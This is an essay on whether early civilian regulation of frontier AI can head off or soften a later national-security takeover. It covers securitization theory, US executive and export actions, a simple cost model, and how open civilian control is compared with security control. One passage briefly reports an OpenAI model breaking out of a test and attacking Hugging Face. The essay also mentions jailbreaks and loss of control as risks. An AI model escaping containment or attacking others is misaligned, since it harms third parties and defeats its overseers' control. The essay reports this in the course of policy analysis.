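# Civilian AI regulation now or national-security control later

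## Background: two ways a state can control advanced AI

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and governments are working out how much control they want over them. That control can take two broad forms. Civilian regulation is oversight under published law by bodies outside the military and the intelligence services. Companies can challenge these bodies' decisions in court, and legislators and the public can examine how the regulation works. In a security takeover, defence, intelligence or executive national-security officials decide how companies build, release and use the leading systems. This counts as a takeover whether or not the companies stay privately owned.

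Some supporters of AI regulation defend it with a lesser-evil argument. They say that governments will take control of advanced AI sooner or later, and that adopting open civilian rules early makes secret or military control less likely, or at least less bad. They are answering a particular complaint about regulation, and they often rely, without saying so, on an idea from international relations about how ordinary political issues turn into emergencies.

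### Frontier models and the companies that build them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Because that level rises as the technology improves, a law that defines "frontier" models by a fixed threshold will gradually stop matching what its drafters had in mind.

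Few organisations can afford to build an advanced AI system. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These numbers are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so I would not rely on the ranking.

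It is more certain that the list is short. OpenAI's fleet alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government could therefore also apply pressure through these cloud companies, which are few in number too.

Neither list covers the whole field. Leading Chinese laboratories have less computing power, but their models' capabilities are globally competitive, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Some developers, notably Chinese ones, also publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones,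 depending on the skill. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Civilian or military control over what five American firms release may therefore delay the spread of a capability by months unless it also reaches open-weight developers.

### Why governments take an interest

Cyber capability is the most immediate reason. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them, and rules against intruders tend to slow engineers too. This capability is also growing fast. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded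 both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Casper and colleagues report that new models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

In biology, the worry is that models give specialist skills to people who lack them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, in UK AISI's internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Several developers say that their own tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. That is weaker than a finding that the risk is high, but it is still likely to concern a health or defence minister.

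Military planners see an opportunity as well as a danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which grew out of dozens of discussions with American national-security leaders, argues that a nation might suddenly be able to use machine intelligence at massive scale for strategic advantage. The United States drew up its present defence plans over decades in which almost no one expected such systems, and the paper concludes that those plans cannot preserve security without deep changes. A state can treat cybercrime and dangerous pathogens much as it treats unsafe aircraft, with inspections and published standards. But if it wants a capability that its rivals lack, it has a reason to get it first and keep it secret.

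### The charge that safety rules concentrate power

Proposals for regulating frontier AI usually use three tools. Licensing requires developers to obtain a permit before training or releasing a model. Reporting duties require developers to tell the government what they are training and what their safety tests found. Compute thresholds determine who must comply based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For instance, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI explains.

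Critics charge that these instruments, though meant to make AI safe, give the government a veto over it and leave the market to a few firms the government likes. Officials who grant permits can also withhold them, delay them, or trade them for favours, and reports give officials knowledge that the public does not have. Compliance costs weigh less on a company with billions in revenue than on a newcomer, so established firms may come to support the rules. On this view, publishers of open-weight models are in the worst position, because they cannot promise a regulator how people will use a model after downloading it.

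One reply is that thresholds are designed to spare small developers, and that the price of chips had left only a few leading firms before the United States licensed anything. Both points have some force, though the first depends on where the threshold is set. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold, from a dozen developers including the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the company's chief executive. That is far more than a university laboratory could afford, but a well-funded start-up could pay it, so the threshold covered more than the largest companies.

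The charge also applies to some instruments more than others. A discretionary permit gives an official much more to bargain with than a duty to publish test results does. But even careful drafting does not fully answer the charge, because a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one. Defenders who use the lesser-evil argument can accept this and ask who will hold that power if a civilian regulator does not.

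### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional powers and secrecy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

Their account, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with page references, distinguishes three ways governments treat an issue. Governments leave some issues alone. Others are political, meaning that officials make decisions and spend money on them under the normal rules, and people argue about them in public. Governments handle securitized issues outside those rules.

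First, a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the existence of a "referent object", the thing with a claim to survive. This is most often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate. The declaration is called a "securitizing move". It succeeds if an audience that matters, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts that the threat is real and urgent and that ordinary procedure cannot deal with it. Exceptional measures then become legitimate. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, but they handle road accidents, which kill more people each year, through ordinary policy.

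Wæver had drawn out the political consequence a few years earlier in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He argued that calling something a security problem is an act, much like making a promise. By using the word "security", an official claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Those in power can therefore use securitization to gain control over an issue. Wæver wrote that something is "a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

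The Copenhagen School deliberately leaves aside whether a threat is real, so a person can hold both that AI is extremely dangerous and that governments are securitizing it. Its members thought securitization was usually bad, because it shuts down democratic debate and can alarm rival states into responding in kind, but they accepted that an aggressor at the border might make it unavoidable. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* argues instead that whether securitization is bad depends on who benefits. She compares what officials said with what they then did. The Clinton administration declared environmental damage a matter of national security, but she argues that its practice did not match its words and that the administration itself was the main beneficiary. One can make the same comparison for AI by checking whether the new powers reduce the danger that officials invoked to get them.

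Two recent papers apply the theory to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the US, the EU and China, and treats narratives of existential and systemic risk as themselves securitizing moves, because they mobilise political attention and institutional authority. A campaigner who warns of human extinction to win a civilian licensing law is therefore also making a case for emergency measures, and cannot control which of the two the audience chooses.

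*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers a reason why securitization may work for some kinds of AI and fail for others. Abstract talk of threats meets little resistance unless people use the technology in their daily work and can compare the talk with their own experience. If this is right, a widely used office assistant is a poor candidate for securitization, and an unreleased model that breaks into computer networks is a very good one. The paper presents this as a prediction of its theory.

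### A scale of state control

A state can control an AI model without owning the company that made it, though discussions of a government takeover often go straight to nationalization, the transfer of AI companies or their key assets into state ownership. Ownership alone also does not determine which part of the state is in charge. The table lists the main possibilities, roughly from least to most state control.

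| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who decides whether a model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Private investors | The company |
| Civilian regulation | Private investors | The company, within published rules; under a licensing law, a civilian regulator subject to the courts |
| De facto licensing | Private investors | Officials in practice, although no law requires a permit |
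| Soft nationalization | Private investors | The company and officials, with the officials' share growing |
| Nationalization | The state | Whichever ministry or board the state appoints |
| Government AGI project | The state, or contractors working for it | The leaders of the state programme |

Soft nationalization means growing government control through contracts, export rules, security requirements and pressure. The term covers many degrees of control, and de facto licensing can be one stage. A government AGI project is a state-led programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. People often compare such a project with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

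A security takeover can happen at any row of the table from de facto licensing down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, the US administration required Anthropic in 2026 to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It did not need to buy the company to do so. Conversely, nationalizing a laboratory would not be a security takeover if the laboratory answered to a civilian ministry, published its accounts and was subject to the courts.

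### The public bodies involved

In the United States the Commerce Department has the main civilian role. Its export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which advanced chips and other sensitive technologies companies may send abroad. The department also houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to NIST, its parent agency for standards and measurement, CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By the autumn of 2026 its name had changed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.

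The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Defense Department, or Pentagon, which runs the armed forces and has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NSA leads work on a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of new models under a June 2026 executive order. Congress controls the agencies' budgets and writes federal law, so it would have to create any statutory licensing system.

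Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. A civilian body can therefore still do much of its work out of public view.

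## The lesser-evil argument, step by step

Supporters of the lesser-evil argument seldom set it out in full. Most of them assert two or three of its steps and leave readers to supply the others. It has five premises:

1. AI's strategic stakes will become obvious to governments.
2. Governments will then take control of it.
3. If they do so late and in alarm, their control will be more secret, more arbitrary and longer-lasting.
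4. If civilian rules are already in place, governments will behave differently.
5. Those rules cost less than the harm they avoid.

The conclusion is that a country should adopt civilian regulation early, even if most people there would prefer none. The first three premises alone give a reason to fear a takeover, but no reason to think that a new law would help.

### How well the premises stand up

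The evidence that governments will notice the stakes is now strong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei says the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his company, Anthropic, showed that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Amodei sells these tools, so he benefits commercially if they seem important. But the US government acted as though it agreed with him when it used export law that same month to force two newer Anthropic models off the market.

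The step from high stakes to state control needs further argument. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses an analogy with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them, so if AI acquires comparable military uses, nobody should expect governments to leave it to the market. That seems right, but it shows only that governments will want some oversight, which a civilian agency could provide.

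In *Locked Down* (August 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht explains why they might go further. Security officials reasonably ask developers whether someone could strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, whether a customer could find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), and whether a spy could steal the weights. Developers can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which does not satisfy an intelligence official. Developers also depend on chips, data centres and investment that a government can restrict, so they give way before anyone passes a law. Leicht thinks such a lockdown could be stable, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch for rival projects.

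Leicht is now certain that all this will happen. In 2025, he argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that a shift to security control was avoidable and that predicting it could help bring it about.

Secrecy is the best-supported part of the third premise. US agencies plan to classify their decisions about which models fall under the new security rules. Leicht expects this secrecy to reinforce itself, because agencies will argue that only they know enough to oversee AI, and nobody without a security clearance will be able to check. As for arbitrariness, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June export order followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. This criticism carries some weight because the article also accepts that a licensing system might be necessary.

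Whether late control lasts longer is less clear. Leicht describes a ratchet, in which officials overreach, critics force them partway back, and some of the new control stays. He also cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the September 2001 attacks, as a late law that strengthened the executive. But powers that governments acquire early and calmly can be just as hard to remove. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in June 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that whatever power people give governments today becomes the floor of governments' future power, and he urged extreme caution in giving it. If he is right, the difficulty of removing powers is also an argument against early regulation.

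The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, for which advocates offer several mechanisms. Winter and Bullock say that a well-informed government can respond to an emergency with milder measures. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for the crisis will have neither. Leicht adds that if outside evaluators test models better than the NSA does, the agency will find it harder to claim the job. He also thinks that many senior officials do not want responsibility for AI and would welcome a good excuse to leave it to others. As evidence that competence matters, he points to CAISI, which seemed close to being shut down before the administration brought it back into AI policy. This is only one case, and although it shows a civilian body regaining a role, it does not show that the body restrained anyone.

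These mechanisms work by persuading officials, and a president intent on control can ignore a good evaluator. A statute is harder to ignore. It also binds the next administration, which is why the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for one. But a statute that creates a civilian regulator and leaves export-control and emergency laws unchanged would give the government another means of control without removing the existing ones.

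The burden of early regulation depends on what the regulator can do. Winter and Bullock mainly want reporting duties, whistleblower protections, model testing and expert staff. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. However, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Amodei wants a regulator that can block or reverse a release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Advocates of such a regulator cannot defend it by citing the small burden of Winter and Bullock's reporting rule.

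### From clumsy laws to secret control

The outcome that advocates fear has changed since 2024. On 31 October of that year, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress and still fail to prevent disasters. It also argued that well-targeted rules could greatly reduce catastrophic risk at a small compliance cost. In this early form of the argument, the evil to avoid was a bad law, and Anthropic did not warn of intelligence agencies taking over.

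The eighteen months ended at the end of April 2026. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to publish their safety policies, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. In an essay published that month, Winter and Bullock wrote that failing to prepare government institutions makes "extremely undemocratic outcomes" more likely, and gave a state-run Manhattan Project for AI as their example.

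Amodei's essay followed on 10 June. He argued that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding rules on four of them: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

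In a framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) described a possible accountable version. The rules would use the same computing threshold as the EU's AI Act, but would cover only developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up could cross the computing threshold and still be exempt. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek penalties or bans in court instead of imposing them itself. They could also limit the agency to acting on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would get a fast route to judicial review. Anthropic presents these safeguards as options for legislators to mix and match, so a law could follow the framework's outline but omit the strongest safeguards.

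The export order came two days after the essay. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes that Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the government's letter offered no standards. Amodei does not quite make the lesser-evil argument, although this contrast makes him look like a supporter of it. He worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. He does not say that his regulator would keep the security agencies out, which is the argument's fourth premise.

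By August, Leicht was treating the takeover as under way and asking what could still limit it. He wants Congress to pass a minimal statute soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, though he accepts that a quick law may be worse than a slow one. He argues that if Congress waits for the midterm elections, a new session and the usual legislative process, the executive will gather much more control in the meantime.

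### Preventing a takeover and softening one

The argument has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that early regulation prevents a takeover, or at least makes one much less likely. The weak form is that if a takeover happens anyway, regulation will make it milder or easier to reverse.

Winter and Bullock make both claims. They say an open, democratic future is more likely if officials have good options other than a last-minute rush to avert disaster, and that if a state project does come, it will go better with informed officials and qualified staff. Leicht makes only the weak claim. He hopes to "take some of the edge off" and concedes that none of his proposals would stop a truly determined government.

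He could hardly claim more, given his other views. If a takeover is certain with or without regulation, regulation cannot prevent it, so anyone who holds the strictest form of the second premise cannot also make the strong claim. The claim is also weak for people who think a takeover very unlikely, since regulation would have little harm to prevent. It works best for someone who thinks a takeover is likely but can still be influenced.

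The weak claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because after any takeover a defender of regulation can say that it would have been worse without the rules. To make it testable, defenders would have to name in advance what they expect regulation to preserve, such as published criteria, a court hearing or an expiry date on emergency orders.

### A simple model

A short calculation shows how the premises fit together. It compares two choices, regulating now and not regulating, and uses five quantities.

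| Term | Meaning | The real-world question |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of early regulation | How far do the rules slow useful work, protect large firms and give officials something to abuse? |
| p<sub>0</sub> | Chance of a takeover without regulation | Will security officials take control if nobody legislates? |
| p<sub>1</sub> | Chance of a takeover with regulation | Do civilian rules restrain officials in a crisis, or make it easier for them to act? |
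| L<sub>0</sub> | Harm from a takeover without regulation | How secret, arbitrary and lasting would improvised control be? |
| L<sub>1</sub> | Harm from a takeover with regulation | Would courts and civilian experts keep a role, or would security agencies inherit a working system of control? |

Without regulation, the expected harm is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the damage it would do, or p<sub>0</sub>·L<sub>0</sub>. With regulation, it is c + p<sub>1</sub>·L<sub>1</sub>. Regulating now is therefore better if

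c < p<sub>0</sub>·L<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>·L<sub>1</sub>.

The right-hand side is the harm that regulation avoids. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the answer changes. In every row, the cost c is 1, the chance of a takeover without regulation is 0.6, and the harm from such a takeover is 10.

| What regulation does | p<sub>1</sub> | L<sub>1</sub> | Harm avoided | Worth the cost of 1? |
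|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a takeover clearly less likely | 0.4 | 10 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Yes |
| Barely changes the odds | 0.55 | 10 | 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 | No |
| Makes a takeover less likely but worse | 0.4 | 14 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | No |
| Leaves the odds alone but makes a takeover milder | 0.6 | 8 | 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 | Yes |

The strong and weak claims correspond to separate terms in the sum. The harm avoided equals (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)·L<sub>0</sub>, the value of making a takeover less likely, plus p<sub>1</sub>·(L<sub>0</sub> − L<sub>1</sub>), the value of making it milder. The last row passes because of the weak claim alone. In the third row, regulation avoids 2 units of harm by making a takeover less likely but adds 1.6 by making it worse.

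With these numbers, the argument has little room for error. If regulation leaves the harm of a takeover at 10, it is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a takeover from 0.6 to below 0.5. Even if it lowers the chance to 0.4, it is not worth having if it also makes a takeover more than a quarter worse.

Regulation could make a takeover worse by giving officials the tools to carry it out. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a scholar named Stout warns that officials could later use a security review to press developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. Stout was discussing the administration's own review scheme, but officials could misuse a civilian regulator's files and powers in the same way. Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers off their list of proposals because of this risk. Bullock (2026) says he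 cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities.

The cost of regulation is also in dispute, partly because people distrust those proposing it. Anthropic and its competitors would all have to obey the rules it recommends, and Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. By August the investor Gavin Baker was describing Anthropic's vision as one where only it and the US government decide who gets the most powerful AI, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A self-interested proposal can still be good, but the accusation is a reason to check who would bear the compliance costs.

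The model leaves out the main reason most supporters want regulation, which is that it might prevent an AI disaster. Someone who expects large safety benefits can subtract them from c. If the result is negative, regulation is worth having even if it does nothing about the takeover problem, as long as it doesn't make that problem worse. The lesser-evil argument is therefore aimed at people who think the rules would do more harm than good if there were no prospect of a takeover.

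### No control, or state control

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (8 June 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright state ownership and "soft" nationalization, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He is responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with developers about taking shares.

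Thierer's main objection is that competition shows a society which ideas work. If the government part-owned the industry, officials would instead decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He would address AI's dangers through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. Winter and Bullock describe his wider position as "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. This approach would also rule out a special licensing system for frontier models.

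On this view c is very large, and there is some historical support for Thierer. Winter and Bullock themselves say that heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. Thierer's position also exposes a gap in the model, which has no row for opposing a takeover directly. If public opposition alone could reduce the chance of a takeover from 0.6 to 0.4, regulation would not be needed to get that result.

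It is doubtful that opposition can do this. Leicht recalls that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, fought the original version of the administration's cybersecurity order and won only a short delay and a shorter review period for new models. Winter and Bullock reply differently. They think most people who want to leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become powerful enough to matter militarily. A libertarian who expects AI to become that powerful has to explain why governments would leave it alone.

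Others want the state in charge. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but market incentives then led the companies to protect investor value. This public-interest argument supports public ownership but not secret control by security officials.

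The case for security control starts from the danger of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, considers a government-run project necessary as well as inevitable. Governments also have resources that companies lack. OpenAI's own blueprint lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Someone who holds this view can accept that a government takeover would be secret and still think it better than the alternative, since publishing what an AI model can do may help attackers. In the model, L<sub>0</sub> would then be small or even negative, and a law that made a takeover less likely would do harm.

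Leicht grants much of this. He thinks the case for security control is too strong on the merits to oppose head-on, but he questions who would catch the government's mistakes. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the investigation. Leicht would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had been investigating instead.

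## Whether civilian control is really more accountable

Advocates of the lesser-evil argument consider a security takeover the greater harm partly because outsiders would struggle to find out what officials had decided or to get it reversed. That is plausible, but advocates often compare civilian regulation as its designers describe it with security control at its worst. A fairer test would follow one decision through both systems. Suppose a company has trained a new model that officials think is too dangerous to release.

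### The civilian route

No federal law requires a licence for a frontier model, so we have to infer what civilian licensing would look like from how the US government regulates other risky products. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points to drugs, vehicles and environmental permits. Approvals there involve some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

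Congress would first pass a statute that sets out which models need approval and on what grounds a regulator may refuse it. The regulator would then write detailed criteria through "notice and comment", in which it publishes a draft, lets anyone object, and must answer the serious objections when it issues the final rule. If it later refuses a model, it must give the company its reasons. The company can sue, and judges can overturn a refusal that goes beyond the statute, skips a required step or has no reasoned basis in the evidence. Journalists and rival firms can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and congressional committees can question the regulator in open hearings.

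These steps require officials to commit to a standard before they know which company it will hurt. That makes favouritism easier to spot, though it does not guarantee a good decision.

In practice, civilian regulation is less open than it sounds. FOIA normally gives agencies twenty working days to respond, but the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The act also exempts confidential business information, which would cover much of what a developer submits. The Food and Drug Administration kept its letters rejecting new drugs confidential until 2025. NIST's early testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency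 with "good cause" can skip public notice and comment, so in an emergency a civilian regulator, too, might act before explaining its decision.

### The security route

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers cannot opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The later steps, in which the government examines a model before release and helps choose its first users, are formally voluntary.

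The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it contains no procedure for refusing a release, and therefore no list of grounds, written reasons or appeal. If a company holds a model back because officials are unhappy, it has no formal decision to challenge.

The nearest thing to a refusal came in June 2026, when the government used export law to make Anthropic suspend two models it had already released. Rozenshtein recounts that the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its suit for records of the government's AI reviews. The filing also cites a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech brought against the United States on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after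 that complaint. The order had lasted eighteen days, and one that short can easily end before a judge considers the merits.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described export control as "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. A civilian department used it, and could move so fast because of the law it chose. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the general rules for federal agencies, exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from notice and comment. Congress has separately exempted most export-control decisions from the act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

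The table sets the two routes side by side.

| Stage | Civilian licensing law | Security route |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that lists the grounds for refusal | An executive order, or an existing export or emergency law |
| Criteria | Published after public comment | Classified, or left to officials' discretion |
| Reasons | Written, and sent to the company | Brief, secret or absent |
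| Courts | Judges check the law, the procedure and the evidence | Judges usually defer, and the government can claim the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case |
| Records | Open to FOIA requests, except for trade secrets and internal advice | The same exceptions, plus classification |
| Congress | Mostly open hearings | Mostly closed briefings |

The differences between civilian and national-security control, and the ways they are smaller than they look, can be seen in requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act exempts properly classified records, as the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), has restated. Protect Democracy requested the text and legal basis of the government's framework for reviewing models, which officials finished in August and have not published. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny,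 2026) reports that on 30 October the White House cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although Protect Democracy had argued in September that the framework appeared to be unclassified.

Classification was only one reason for the refusal. The only record the office offered on legal authority was a draft executive order, which it withheld under the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice. Any civilian regulator can use the same exemption.

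### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a further problem in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy of national-security agencies, which prevents outsiders from seeing how they reach decisions. Inside it is a second box, because the agencies increasingly rely on AI systems whose reasoning their users, and even the programmers, cannot follow. Even if outsiders got past the secrecy, officials could not fully explain decisions made with these systems.

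Deeks writes about agencies that use AI, for example to pick out possible targets in drone footage. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, reviews the book that grew out of this work and explains how the usual checks fail. Government lawyers must judge whether an operation is legal, but they struggle to trace the data behind the system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, so they cannot tell which incidents to investigate.

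Officials deciding whether to withhold a model have to guess from its performance on certain tests how it would behave in the world. A civilian regulator would have to guess too, so moving the decision to one would remove only the secrecy. That would still be valuable, because outside researchers could repeat a published test and find its mistakes, or argue that the result did not justify withholding the model. If the test is classified, only insiders can catch its mistakes, and Deeks warns that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials.

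Hickok, who is critical of the executive order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not explain why a company should not know who decides, what level of danger is too much, or how to appeal.

### Why secrecy persists

A short period of secret control might be tolerable, but it could become a long one because secrecy creates jobs and income that depend on it. Once an agency classifies its work on AI, it hires staff with security clearances, builds secure facilities and asks Congress for a budget to maintain both. Contractors with cleared staff keep winning contracts because few rivals can bid. Secrecy can last without a conspiracy because everyone involved has something to lose if the work becomes public.

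Ordinary defence buying offers some support for the last step. Sitaraman and Pascal write in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the Pentagon keeps returning to firms whose systems arrive late, over budget or faulty, because it has few alternatives and has already spent so much. They warn that AI contracts may follow the same pattern. Leading developers may not object. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the government's review rules and that open-source developers were largely left out. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage.

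This evidence is indirect, since secret oversight of AI models is too new to know how long it will last. Surveillance law has a longer record, which gives some hope. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying inside the United States, worked almost entirely in secret until Congress told the government to review the court's most important opinions for release. The public then learned how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel concludes that the government can disclose more than people commonly assume. But Congress acted only in 2015, thirty-seven years after it created the court and two years after Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders.

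### How civilian agencies go wrong

Critics of regulation can fairly reply that civilian powers are easy to abuse. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the second Trump administration governs by using its control over things other people need, such as funding, visas and exports, to reward allies and punish enemies. In one of its examples, the Compact for Higher Education, the administration needed no intelligence agency to put pressure on universities. It offered them privileged access to federal money in return for new obligations, and backed the offer with threats over grants and visas.

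The other danger is capture by industry. The same Just Security essay suggests that large AI companies gain more from influencing officials than from a comprehensive law, and that making the current review process mandatory would only entrench them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write the current process into law unchanged.

A civilian agency can also become less open quickly. Hickok writes that within days of the June executive order, news reports revealed that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's public mission did not prevent that request. A law requiring publication would have been harder to get around, because officials would have had to break it or persuade Congress to change it.

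Security agencies have overseers, including inspectors general, government lawyers, congressional committees and the surveillance court. Federal law requires the president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees, and Deeks proposes that statute as a model for high-risk AI in national security. Executive Order 14409 does not require any reporting to Congress, so in this respect a covert operation abroad gets closer supervision than the review of a commercial AI model.

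These checks are weaker than they appear. Deeks describes committees short of staff and expertise, and courts that mostly defer. According to Patel, the administration was making sweeping cuts to agencies' internal oversight staff by July 2025. A company that can sue under a published rule depends less on the goodwill of the executive it is complaining about.

### The democratic case for public ownership

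Some writers on the left think the comparison should start with who controls frontier AI now. Private companies make most of the decisions about it, and voters have no say in choosing their directors. On this view, state ownership would be a democratic gain.

Schneier and Sanders make the milder version of the case. They would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed in the financial markets, and split them in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and they expect publicly owned models to be more open and more responsive to citizens.

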